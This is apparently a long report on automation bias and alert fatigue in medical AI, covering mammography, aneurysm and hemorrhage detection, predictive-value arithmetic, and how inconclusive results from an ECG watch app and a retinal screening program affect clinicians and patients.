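In Chen's study, the software also marked images from 14 women without cancer. Readers recalled fewer of these women with AI than without it, raising specificity in this group from 21% to 39%. The researchers concluded that readers may be able to dismiss false marks, and advised manufacturers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers.

The difference makes sense if people resist wrong output when they can check it easily. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot and see that it is overlapping tissue, but to catch a finding the software missed, she would have to search the whole image unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports more generally that people defer to a system more often when its output is harder to verify.

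But the readers may have been relying on the software rather than resisting it. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI and only two did so with it. The software had placed three marks on the images, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. A reader who was already worried about a spot could well take a score of 10% as reassurance, which in this case would lead her to the right answer. If the software gave a low score to a cancer, the same reliance could lead her to miss it.

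In Festor's study, intensive care physicians stopped most unsafe recommendations, but the recommended doses were extreme. Rainey's participants also lost little accuracy (4.8 points) when the program's diagnosis was wrong. They had good reason to be wary of such an unreliable program, and their average trust in it fell from about 4 to 3.3 on a 0-to-5 scale. Nearly half of them took part on a mobile phone or tablet, where a subtle fracture is hard to see, so their answers may not reflect how they read X-rays at work.

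Leroy's participants were less wary. On a scale from 0 to 2, they rated their confidence at an average of 1.33 with the program and 1.09 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Their accuracy was lower with the program (57% against 67%), but this difference was not significant either. They were about as confident when the program was wrong as when it was right.

### Does experience protect?

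It seems obvious that experts should be better at recognizing a wrong output. Three of the studies compared groups with different amounts of experience.

| Study | Group | People | Accuracy with wrong output | Comparison figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 11 | 19.8% | 79.7% with correct output |
| | Moderately experienced | 11 | 24.8% | 81.3% with correct output |
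| | Very experienced | 5 | 45.5% | 82.3% with correct output |
| Rainey and colleagues | Students | 54 | 49.4% | 59.0% before any AI output |
| | Radiographers | 40 | 64.3% | 68.6% before any AI output |
| Leroy and colleagues | Still in training | 10 | 0% (0 of 4 decisions) | 65% without the program |
| | Training completed | 11 | 67% (4 of 6 decisions) | 68% without the program |

In every study, the more experienced group was right more often when the AI was wrong. This does not show that experience reduces over-reliance, because experts would probably also be right more often without AI. To show that it does, researchers would need to find that incorrect AI output reduces experts' accuracy less than it reduces the accuracy of less experienced clinicians.

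Dratsch and colleagues cannot show that experience protects radiologists from wrong AI suggestions, because that depends on how each group would have scored alone. If the very experienced radiologists would have scored 80% alone and the inexperienced ones 45%, wrong suggestions lowered the experienced group's score by about 35 percentage points and the inexperienced group's by about 25. With other assumed scores, the experienced group would have lost less than the inexperienced group.

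The researchers' best evidence that experience matters comes from suggestions that were too high on the scale, which in practice could lead to needless recalls and biopsies. They scored how far each radiologist leaned toward these suggestions, and the average was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. Even this comparison included only five very experienced radiologists. The "moderately experienced" radiologists had read mammograms for an average of only 13 months, compared with almost 11 years for the very experienced group, so the experiment provides little evidence about the many radiologists in between.

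In Rainey's study, which has a baseline for each group, students lost 9.6 percentage points when the AI diagnosis was wrong, and radiographers lost 4.3. These figures are averages across examinations. Pooling all the individual decisions gives losses of about 6.4 and 4.1 points. With only 53 student decisions and 39 radiographer decisions made after a wrong diagnosis, a difference this small could easily be chance.

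The evidence that the students were more easily swayed is firmer. After seeing the AI diagnosis, they said it had changed their mind in 32.7% of responses, compared with 19.3% for radiographers, a statistically significant difference. Yet the radiographers gained at least as much from correct diagnoses (14.7 points, against 13.0 for students). They may therefore have been better at telling good advice from bad, though the study was too small to establish this.

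The contrast in Leroy's study is the most striking but has the weakest evidence. When the program was wrong, trainees made only four decisions, all incorrect. The 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 0% to 60%, and for the trained clinicians it runs from 22% to 96%. The two groups' ten decisions concerned only two children, including River, whose notes contained the diagnosis.

Leroy and colleagues also suggest that experience can lead to under-reliance, because trained clinicians may trust their own judgment too much to use good suggestions. When the program was correct, trained clinicians were right in nine of 16 decisions (56%), compared with 11 of 16 for trainees. A gap of two decisions is very weak evidence, but the idea fits a study of another kind of software. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses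 from a language model helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists. The specialists may have ignored useful suggestions, or they may have already thought of them.

Experts were harder to mislead in other studies too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false marks strongly affected inexperienced readers but had no effect on very experienced ones, though the study had only nine readers. Leroy and colleagues cite research on wound diagnosis in which certified training and experience as a physician reduced agreement with wrong recommendations but did not eliminate it.

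*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes chest X-ray experiments in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. The review found no comparable experiment in ultrasound, where the clinician has to judge the AI's suggestions while moving the probe.

These results are a reason for manufacturers to test beginners and specialists separately. Beginners are likely to make more wrong decisions when the software fails, but they may also benefit most when it works. Testing only senior radiologists could miss both effects, and testing only residents could not show whether the product helps their supervisors.

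## How false positives change reliance

False positives can make users rely on software too much or too little. A radiologist may believe a single false mark and conclude that a healthy patient has a disease, but after many false marks she may start to discount them all, including the correct ones. Most of the experiments described so far were too short for readers to learn much about the software, so they mainly measured the first effect. Evidence of the second comes largely from laboratory studies of alarms and from radiologists who work with AI alerts every day.

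### The pull of one false mark

A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in a brain artery that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists looked for aneurysms on 20 magnetic resonance (MR) scans of the brain's arteries. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from a commercial AI program and once without. In each session, only half of the scans had marks, which helped balance out practice effects.

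Ten scans had at least one false mark. These marks were real mistakes by the program, mostly on a loop in a vessel or on a small funnel-shaped widening where a branch begins. The radiologists rated each stretch of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm) and said whether the patient needed a follow-up examination. The table shows their answers for the ten falsely marked spots.

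| Readers (three per group) | Rated "certainly no aneurysm" without marks | Rated "certainly no aneurysm" with marks | Follow-up advised without marks | Follow-up advised with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

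Without the marks, the three groups were almost equally sure that these spots were harmless. This baseline, which the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues lacked, shows that the experts had no initial advantage on the falsely marked spots. Even so, the marks had a statistically significant effect only on the beginners.

However, each set of 30 ratings came from only three people judging the same ten spots, so one very suggestible resident could account for most of the beginners' change. The researchers also treated the ratings as independent in their statistical test, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Finally, a significant change in one group and none in the others is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the groups.

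Parts of the procedure probably increased the marks' influence on the readers. Before the first session, the researchers showed the readers five correct marks to build their trust, and they told them to look at the marks before the original images. But the readers knew they were looking for aneurysms and had no other patients waiting, so they may have examined each mark more carefully than they would at work.

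### What a false mark costs the patient

Nearly all the extra follow-up that the inexperienced readers recommended was further MR scans, which rose from 9 without the marks to 21 with them. Their recommendations for catheter angiography, an invasive X-ray examination of the arteries, stayed at one. An unnecessary MR scan does little physical harm, but it costs money, and the patient may spend months worrying about an aneurysm she does not have.

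The marks also raised these readers' sensitivity from 69% to 100% on the real aneurysms, all of which the program seems to have been able to detect. To compare this benefit with the harm, we need to know how often correct and false marks would occur in practice. The researchers cite a prevalence of 2%, and a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5% for programs of this type. Among 1,000 patients, such a program would correctly flag about 18 of the 20 with an aneurysm and falsely flag about 162 of the 980 without one.

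If inexperienced readers responded as they did in the experiment, the false flags would lead to about 65 needless follow-up examinations (40% of 162). The correct flags would help them find about six more aneurysms (31% of 18), or one for every 11 needless examinations. That might be worthwhile if the extra aneurysms were dangerous, but neuroradiologists disagree about how to follow up small ones that have not burst. The estimate is based on three residents. Their supervisors would normally check their reports and might cancel some of the examinations.

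### Acting on an alert and trusting silence

Researchers who study alarms separate compliance (acting when a system signals) from reliance in the narrow sense (not acting while it is silent). If a program flags suspected brain hemorrhages, a radiologist complies by opening a flagged scan at once. She relies on the program in this sense if she leaves unflagged scans for later or searches them less carefully.

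Meyer (2001) proposed this distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, after an experiment in which students performed a task that resembled controlling a production process. They had a warning indicator, which was informative for some students and not for others. The students partly adjusted to the quality of the warnings, but they kept responding to uninformative ones until the end of the experiment. Uninformative warnings were hardest to ignore when the indicator was part of the display the students were judging. A mark drawn directly on a scan is similarly part of the image being judged.

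In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer went on to analyze how people ought to respond. Compliance should depend on the PPV, and narrow reliance on the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of the system's negative results that are true. If a program flags far too many scans but never misses a hemorrhage, a radiologist has good reason to doubt its flags but not its negative results.

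### Do false alarms damage both?

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006, published in *Human Factors* in 2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while they watched a gauge for system failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, because students had to work out its value and compare it with a safe range that changed every 30 seconds. Failures occurred in 40 of the 80 test trials.

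One group worked without an aid. The other three groups each had a voice alert that was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures announced, out of 40 | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms, in 40 trials without a failure | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
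| Average time to respond to a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average time to respond to a correct alert | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

False alarms reduced compliance. Students with the aid prone to false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a correct alert as those with the perfect aid, presumably because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

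False alarms also reduced narrow reliance. This aid never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the joystick while it was silent. But their average tracking error was 243, compared with 131 or less for students with the perfect aid or none at all. Students with the miss-prone aid, who had good reason to watch the gauge, also tracked poorly (182), but they responded to alerts as quickly as students with the perfect aid. Misses therefore reduced only narrow reliance, while false alarms also reduced students' response to alerts.

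Students did worse with the false-alarm-prone aid than with no aid, but the experiment exaggerated the problem in one respect, because the aid gave a false alarm in 80% of the trials without a failure, far more often than a typical hemorrhage program does. The figures are also imprecise because each group had only eight students, or seven in the miss-prone group after the researchers excluded one.

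Dixon and colleagues suggest that the frequent alerts may have interrupted the joystick task, or that students may have checked the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alert. They also suggest that false alarms, which are easier to notice than misses, may have led students to regard the aid as generally unreliable. In an earlier experiment, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of pilots who used similar aids while flying simulated drones (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*). Frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention toward the gauges and away from their other tasks.

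Each of Dixon's imperfect aids made only one kind of error, whereas most real systems make both. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler therefore gave 60 students cues that could make either kind of error. The students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, they saw a red cue if the digit was predicted to be there and a green cue if it was not.

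For two of the groups, the green cue was right 90% of the time in both, while the red cue was right 95% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Students with the more accurate red cue also used the green cue, but students with the less accurate red cue showed no sign of using it. In two other groups, the researchers varied the accuracy of the green cue instead, which had no detectable effect on how students responded to the red cue.

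These results match Dixon's, but they cast doubt on the explanation that people notice false alarms more. The two cues were equally visible, and students learned after every trial whether their answer was correct. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing something than of raising a false alarm, so any loss of trust makes them stop relying on an all-clear.

Other experiments suggest that false alarms are not always worse than misses. Rice (2009) had people search aerial photographs for weapons and found that misses also reduced compliance, but less than they reduced reliance. Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in PPV. The evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is fairly consistent, but how harmful they are compared with misses seems to depend on the task and the number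 of each.

Trusting the program less when it is silent might even be good for patients. Dixon's students wasted attention by watching the gauge during silence, but a radiologist has to read the unflagged scans anyway. If false alarms made her less trusting of the silence, they could protect her against omission errors. But Chen's mammography readers missed more of the cancers that the software left unmarked, even though it had put false marks on most mammograms from women without cancer.

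Radiologists who assume that the manufacturer tuned a program for high sensitivity may instead take frequent false positives as a sign that it misses very little. Many readers in the aneurysm experiment made that assumption and worried little about aneurysms the program might miss.

### Why most alerts are false when disease is rare

As in the earlier breast-screening example, a fairly accurate program can produce mostly false alerts. Bayes' rule gives the PPV from the program's sensitivity (Se), its specificity (Sp) and the prevalence (p), which is the share of scanned patients who have the disease:

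PPV = Se × p / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]

The numerator is the share of all scans that the program flags correctly. The denominator adds the share that it flags wrongly, so the formula divides the true flags by all the flags.

CuraRad-ICH, which FDA cleared in 2020, helps radiologists prioritize head scans that may show a hemorrhage. According to Innolitics' *CuraRad-ICH*, its sensitivity was 90.6% and its specificity 93.1% in a test on 388 scans. At a prevalence of 1%, its PPV is:

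PPV = 0.906 × 0.01 / (0.906 × 0.01 + 0.069 × 0.99) = 0.00906 / 0.07737 ≈ 12%

At a prevalence of 15%, it is:

PPV = 0.906 × 0.15 / (0.906 × 0.15 + 0.069 × 0.85) = 0.1359 / 0.19455 ≈ 70%

The reason for the difference is easier to see in a group of 10,000 scans.

| | 1% prevalence | 15% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a hemorrhage | 100 | 1,500 |
| Correct flags | 91 | 1,359 |
| False flags | 683 | 587 |
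| PPV | 12% | 70% |
| Hemorrhages among unflagged scans | 9 of 9,226 | 141 of 8,054 |

The number of false flags is similar in both columns because most patients in each have no hemorrhage. The number of correct flags is 15 times higher in the second column. A radiologist who reads routine outpatient scans and one who reads scans of badly injured patients could therefore reasonably have very different opinions of the same program.

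The manufacturer's test results can give users too favorable an impression. In that test, 55% of the scans showed a hemorrhage, which gives a PPV of 94% by the formula. (Innolitics lists a PPV of 89.1%, but that is the NPV implied by the test's sensitivity and specificity.) Users who expected nearly every flag to be true would be disappointed at a hospital where only 1% of scans showed a hemorrhage.

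Higher sensitivity alone does little to raise PPV. NeuroICH, another hemorrhage program, has a sensitivity of 94.81% and a specificity of 92.53%, according to Innolitics. At 1% prevalence, its PPV would be about 11%, slightly lower than that of CuraRad-ICH despite its higher sensitivity, because its specificity is slightly lower. For half of CuraRad-ICH's flags to be correct at this prevalence, its specificity would have to rise from 93.1% to about 99.1%. The manufacturer could raise specificity by making the program flag only the most suspicious scans, but it would then miss more hemorrhages.

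The aneurysm programs in the earlier estimate have the same problem. Only 18 of their 180 flags would be correct, or 10%. (The researchers give 11.3%, but the figures they cite yield 10.1%.)

An AI program can seem inaccurate to radiologists even when it performs as well as the manufacturer promised. Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues call this the "accuracy paradox" in *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting*, and use it to explain why radiologists disliked a program for detecting blocked brain arteries in patients with suspected stroke.

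### What radiologists say about hemorrhage alerts

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for a national network. In their daily work, they used CINA, a program that marks suspected hemorrhages on head scans. Only 18.5% agreed that its false positives were rare enough to be acceptable.

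Half of the 65 respondents (50.8%) said they trusted the program when it agreed with their own interpretation, but only two (3.1%) trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. About a third (33.8%, 95% confidence interval 23.5% to 46.0%) agreed that the extra time they spent on false positives outweighed the program's benefits. This view was more common among neuroradiologists (12 of 23) than among the others (10 of 42). Neuroradiologists may have had less to gain from help with a task they knew well, but the survey did not test this.

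The percentages count only people who agreed or strongly agreed. Respondents could also answer "neutral", so the 3.1% does not mean the other 96.9% distrusted a conflicting result.

Twenty of these 65 radiologists (30.8%) said that false alerts made them second-guess their own decisions, so frequent false positives did not simply teach the group to ignore the program. About as many (32.3%) felt legally vulnerable when they overrode it, and one worried that a conflicting result could "frame" him or her. Two readers in the aneurysm experiment also said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked spot for legal reasons, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. A false positive can therefore lead to a needless scan without convincing anyone that the patient is ill. A survey question about trust would not detect this influence.

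### What radiologists do

Only four of the 65 respondents (6.2%) said they tended to examine a scan less thoroughly after a negative AI result. Del Gaizo and colleagues caution that this figure is self-reported and that respondents may have been reluctant to admit to careless work. They may also not have noticed a change in their own reading. The loss of sensitivity in Chen's experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly everyone examines unmarked images as carefully as before. But Chen studied mammograms and a different program, so we cannot infer from her results how many of the surveyed radiologists were mistaken.

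The radiologists in the aneurysm experiment also read faster with the marks, taking an average of 136 seconds per scan instead of 179, a reduction of 24%. Very experienced readers, whose ratings the false marks had not changed, sped up by almost as much. They may have worked more efficiently because the marks directed them to the places that mattered, or they may have searched the rest of the scan less thoroughly. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because the researchers did not test how readers performed when the program missed an aneurysm. Several readers commented that such software encourages complacency.

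By contrast, only 10.8% of the surveyed radiologists said the hemorrhage program had reduced their reading time. They may have misjudged this, but they also worked in less favorable conditions than the aneurysm readers, who had the marks from the start. Some of those surveyed reported that the AI result arrived late or was unavailable when they dictated their report. A late false alert can force a radiologist to reopen a scan she has already finished.

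Studies of hospital worklists show that hemorrhage alerts can change what radiologists do despite their doubts. Kim, Jang and Oh found that after one program was introduced, radiologists changed the order in which they read the day's scans and reached hemorrhage cases sooner, with no loss of diagnostic performance. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* reports shorter delays before radiologists opened the scans of inpatients and outpatients, but no statistically significant reduction for emergency patients.

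These findings do not contradict the survey. Opening a flagged scan early requires much less trust than changing a diagnosis because of the flag. In some hospitals, the radiologist does not choose whether to open flagged scans early. In *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence*, O'Neill, Xi and colleagues (2020) studied a system that reorders the scans in the queue and found that it shortened the time to a report for scans with a hemorrhage. With such a system, a faster report may show only that the radiologist read the next scan on her list.

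### When it makes sense to discount an alert

Whether a radiologist should act on an alert depends on the PPV and on the consequences of acting. Suppose that acting needlessly costs C and that failing to act on a real hemorrhage costs M. Acting is worthwhile if:

PPV × M > (1 − PPV) × C

At a PPV of 12%, acting on a flag is justified only if missing a hemorrhage is more than about 7.5 times as bad as acting needlessly. A second look at the scan easily meets this condition, since it takes perhaps half a minute and a missed hemorrhage can kill. Reversing a patient's blood-thinning medication might not, because that can cause a dangerous clot. A radiologist can therefore reasonably recheck every flagged scan but refuse to base treatment on a flag alone.

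A flag that contradicts a radiologist's own negative reading is even less likely to be right than the PPV suggests, because her reading is evidence too. For example, a radiologist might find 95% of hemorrhages on her own and wrongly report one in 2% of healthy patients. If she and CuraRad-ICH make mistakes independently, the program would contradict her negative readings with about 669 false flags and four or five correct ones among 10,000 scans with a prevalence of 1%. Fewer than one in 100 of these flags would be right.

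By this calculation, the radiologists in the survey were sensible not to trust the program when it conflicted with their impression, provided they looked again. Checking all the conflicting flags at half a minute each would take five to six hours and could reveal four or five hemorrhages that the radiologist had missed. The true number would probably be lower, because people and programs tend to miss the same faint hemorrhages, but even one or two would probably justify the time. The survey had no question about whether radiologists looked again.

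Knowing why the program tends to fail also helps. In their comments, the surveyed radiologists blamed many false alerts on harmless calcium deposits, movement, and streaks or distortions near the skull. A radiologist who sees the program's mark on a familiar calcium deposit can dismiss it within seconds and still take other marks seriously. Triage software such as CuraRad-ICH does not mark a location, so she has to search the whole scan before dismissing the flag. Each false positive then takes longer to dismiss, and she learns less about the program's weaknesses.

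Discounting flags becomes dangerous when a radiologist applies the same level of doubt everywhere. Suppose she learns from outpatient scans that seven flags in eight are false, then covers a trauma unit where 15% of scans show bleeding. Most of the flags there will be true, and doubting them could delay treatment for patients who are bleeding.

Alert fatigue can also make people miss true alerts. People with alert fatigue respond less because they have dealt with so many alerts, however likely the next one is to be true. A radiologist who discounts alerts rationally would pay more attention to a flag on the scan of a patient with a head injury, while a fatigued one might dismiss it as quickly as the rest. In Dixon's experiment, false alarms made students worse at telling failures from normal readings, not just more reluctant to report failures. However, the test trials took only 40 minutes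 in total, so they provide little evidence about fatigue that builds up over months.

Dixon's students found out after every trial whether they had been right, but radiologists often do not. If a radiologist wrongly dismisses a correct flag and hears nothing more about the patient, she will remember it as another false positive. Her estimate of the program's PPV will fall, and she will be more likely to dismiss the next correct flag. To find out how many flags were really false, someone would have to check the dismissed cases against later scans and medical records.

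## What happens when the AI returns no result

Clinicians sometimes wrongly treat a failed analysis as a sign that the patient is healthy. In a 2025 experiment, clinicians who read that an AI had abstained from judging a condition left more of the sick patients untreated than clinicians working without AI. Such messages are common. In its main clinical study, the first ECG app for the Apple Watch gave no result for about one recording in eight. Few researchers have studied how people respond to these messages.

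### Four causes, often one message

The right response to a failed analysis depends on its cause.

| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Poor input | The user moves during a heart recording | A better recording |
| Patient or condition outside the program's scope | The heart beats too fast for the program to classify | Another test, or a clinician's judgment |
| Low confidence | A child shows some signs of autism but also has a language disorder | More evidence, often from a specialist |
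| Technical failure | The connection to the server drops | A repair, or working without the program |

Apple's *ECG app Instructions for Use* attributes poor recordings to problems such as movement or a loose watch, but adds that a small percentage of people have physical conditions that prevent a good signal. These people may get no result even if they tighten the strap and sit still.

Manufacturers also tend to use one message for several causes. The first Apple ECG app recorded the heart for 30 seconds and looked for atrial fibrillation. According to FDA's 2018 file on the app, which Innolitics reproduces, the result could be "Sinus Rhythm" (a normal, regular beat), "Atrial Fibrillation" or "Inconclusive". The algorithm itself distinguished five reasons for an inconclusive result:

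- a regular rhythm above 100 beats per minute
- a heart rate above 120
- a heart rate below 50
- some other abnormal rhythm
- a poor recording

All five reasons for returning no result appeared under the title "Inconclusive". A line of text below the title named the cause only if it was a poor reading. For the other four reasons, the text advised users to talk to a doctor if they felt unwell or kept getting the result. Users with poor readings did not get this advice, even if they felt unwell.

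A person in atrial fibrillation at 80 beats per minute would see "Atrial Fibrillation", while a person in the same rhythm at 130 would see "Inconclusive", although the faster rhythm may need treatment sooner. The app displayed the average heart rate, so an attentive user could have guessed that a high heart rate had caused the inconclusive result. But the algorithm had already identified the reason, and the app could have displayed it.

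Apple separated most of these cases in version 2.0. FDA's 2020 clearance file, also on Innolitics, lists "Poor Recording", "Low Heart Rate" and "High Heart Rate" as separate results. The file lists low and high heart rates separately for the first app too, so Apple may have made part of this change earlier. The new version could also identify atrial fibrillation at up to 150 beats per minute. "Inconclusive" remained, and according to Apple's 2023 instructions, it could still mean either too much noise in the signal or a rhythm problem that the app cannot classify.

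### What the user can do next

After a failed analysis, a user has roughly five options.

| Response | When it makes sense | Error that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test | The user can fix the cause, such as a loose strap | Delay, if the cause is the patient's condition |
| Judge without the program | A clinician has enough other evidence | Letting the message influence the judgment |
| Refer the patient | Symptoms or risk factors still need an explanation | Needless appointments for healthy people |
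| Read the message as normal | Never | Missed disease |
| Read the message as a warning | Failed analyses are clearly more common in people with the disease | Needless worry, tests or treatment |

Repeating the test can mislead the user. A man whose heart is racing might record it again and again until his pulse drops below 100 and the app displays "Sinus Rhythm". The final result is correct, but it does not explain why his heart was racing, and he may now decide not to call a doctor.

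The wording of the no-result message matters more to a watch owner at home than to a physician, who can order a standard ECG. FDA's file on the first watch ECG app lists a poor signal that leads to a missed rhythm problem as a separate health risk from a false negative. It also lists over-reliance that leads people to ignore acute symptoms.

### Is "no result" neutral information?

A failed analysis would give no information about whether a patient has the disease if failures were equally common in people with and without it. The user could then judge the patient as before. The main clinical study of the first ECG app provides enough detail to check whether failures were equally common in both groups.

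Apple's researchers enrolled 602 people, about half of them in atrial fibrillation at the time. Each person made a recording with the app during a standard 12-lead ECG, and three cardiologists classified the recordings without knowing the app's result. The study had no app result for 46 people. The researchers had excluded 14 of them because they had a history of intermittent atrial fibrillation, and most of the others had technical faults in their data, such as recordings that would not synchronize.

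Of the remaining 556 recordings, the app classified 488, could not read 49 and left 19 unclassified because the heart rate or rhythm was outside its range. The table covers the 540 people whose standard ECG showed atrial fibrillation or a normal rhythm.

| App result | Atrial fibrillation (277 people) | Normal rhythm (263 people) |
|---|---|---|
| "Atrial Fibrillation" | 236 | 1 |
| "Sinus Rhythm" | 4 | 238 |
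| Unreadable | 30 | 18 |
| Unclassified | 7 | 6 |

The app's reported sensitivity was 98.3% (236 of 240), which excludes the 37 people with atrial fibrillation who got no result. Including them, the app gave the correct finding to 236 of 277 people with the condition, or 85.2%. The reported figure is useful for judging how well the app performs when it gives an answer, and the lower figure for judging how likely a person with atrial fibrillation is to get a correct one.

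The app gave no result for 37 of the 277 people with atrial fibrillation (13.4%) and 24 of the 263 with a normal rhythm (9.1%). A failed analysis was therefore about 1.5 times as common in people with the condition. Chance could explain the difference, because the 95% confidence interval for this likelihood ratio, about 0.9 to 2.4, includes 1.

A likelihood ratio can be used to update the odds of disease:

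Odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose a watch owner has a 2% probability of being in atrial fibrillation when she makes a recording. The table shows how each result would change that probability.

| App result | Likelihood ratio | Chance of atrial fibrillation afterward |
|---|---|---|
| "Atrial Fibrillation" | 224 | 82% |
| No result | 1.5 | 2.9% |
| "Sinus Rhythm" | 0.016 | 0.03% |

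The 82% figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single false positive. Even so, she can clearly learn very little about atrial fibrillation from a failed analysis. At the upper end of the confidence interval, her chance of having it would still be only about 5%. But if she reads the message as a normal result, she treats a 2.9% chance as if it were 0.03%, which is about 90 times too low.

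An inconclusive result can be a sign of another rhythm problem. Thirteen people in the study had an app result and a rhythm that was neither normal nor ordinary atrial fibrillation. The app left six of them unclassified (46%), compared with six of the 263 people with a normal rhythm (2%). Thirteen people are too few for a reliable estimate, and some difference is expected because the app was designed to leave such rhythms unclassified. Still, an unclassified result is a reason to see a doctor, while an unreadable one is mainly a reason to try again. The app titled both "Inconclusive", which made this difference easy to miss. It also displayed "Sinus Rhythm" for four of the 13 people, so a definite result can be more misleading than a failed analysis.

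Cardiologists who read the app's tracings themselves also found 24 of 267 from people with atrial fibrillation unreadable (9.0%), compared with 10 of 261 from people with a normal rhythm (3.8%). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The algorithm may therefore have rejected more recordings from people with atrial fibrillation because those recordings were harder to read. Age could be one reason, since the group with atrial fibrillation was on average 14 years older.

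The study probably understates how often the app fails at home, because participants received coaching on posture and grip and rested for five minutes before recording.

### How a strict filter makes a program look better

Leaving out failed analyses can also distort comparisons between products. In its 2025 draft guidance on AI, FDA describes two fictional phone apps, A and B, that check images for a skin disease. They use the same diagnostic model, but A has a stricter filter for poor images. Some of the images that A rejects are sharp but hard to diagnose. Because A's results exclude these hard cases, A appears more accurate than B. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because whether a case is missing depends on what the answer would have been.

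FDA gives no numbers, but an invented example shows the effect. Suppose 200 people with the disease photograph their skin. The model detects the disease in 152 of 160 easy images and would detect it in half of the 40 difficult ones. App A rejects 30 of the difficult images, and app B rejects four.

| | App A (strict filter) | App B (lenient filter) |
|---|---|---|
| Images rejected | 30 | 4 |
| People whose disease the app detects | 157 | 170 |
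| Sensitivity without rejected images | 92.4% (157 of 170) | 86.7% (170 of 196) |
| Sensitivity with rejected images counted as errors | 78.5% (157 of 200) | 85.0% (170 of 200) |

The last row shows the worst-case analysis FDA recommends, in which the manufacturer assumes the model would have got every rejected case wrong. This analysis reverses the ranking of the two apps. FDA also advises manufacturers to report the share of cases the filter rejects and to check whether those cases are really low quality.

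Apple's study had goals of 90% for sensitivity and 92% for specificity, and its protocol counted only classifiable recordings. Counting every failed analysis as an error would have changed the outcome, because the app would have missed both goals, with 85.2% sensitivity and 90.5% specificity.

However, a worst-case analysis can be too harsh, because a failed analysis is often less dangerous than a wrong answer. A user who sees "no disease" may stop worrying, while one who sees "unable to analyze" may go to a dermatologist. If everyone with a rejected image did so and got the right diagnosis, app A would lead to 187 diagnoses and app B to 174. If nobody did, the figures would be 157 and 170. App A leads to more diagnoses only if more than half of the people with rejected images get the right diagnosis another way. This comparison ignores the cost of sending healthy people to a dermatologist,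 which would also be higher with A. The manufacturer cannot choose the better filter without knowing what users do after a rejection.

### Rejected eye photographs in Thailand

In Google's early trials in Thailand, the rule after a failed analysis was always to refer the patient. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for around 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Without Google's program, nurses sent photographs of patients' eyes to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The program could look for diabetic eye disease in less than ten minutes.

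For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the program at 11 clinics. They found that the clinics often could not produce images of the quality the model required. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the program rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with a rejected image had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day.

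This was a sensible precaution for patients with eye disease, but a healthy patient without a car could lose a day's pay because the photograph was taken in a dim room. The nurses were frustrated, especially when they could see no sign of disease in the photograph. Some spent time retaking or editing images that the program had rejected.

Editing a photograph might get it past the filter, but it cannot provide the missing detail as retaking the photograph can. The program would then return a result for an image that its designers wanted it to reject. The nurses edited images for an understandable reason, since doing so could spare a patient the journey. A laboratory test of the program's accuracy would not have revealed that they were doing this.

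Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours. Google's team then worked with local staff on new procedures. One idea was to train nurses to use their own judgment in borderline cases, which would avoid some unnecessary trips but could cause nurses to miss disease.

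The rejection rate in Thailand was much higher than that of IDx-DR, which returned no result for about 4% to 5% of final submissions, but the Thai rate counts individual images. A clinic may take several photographs before its final submission, so the share of rejected images can be high even if most patients eventually get a result.

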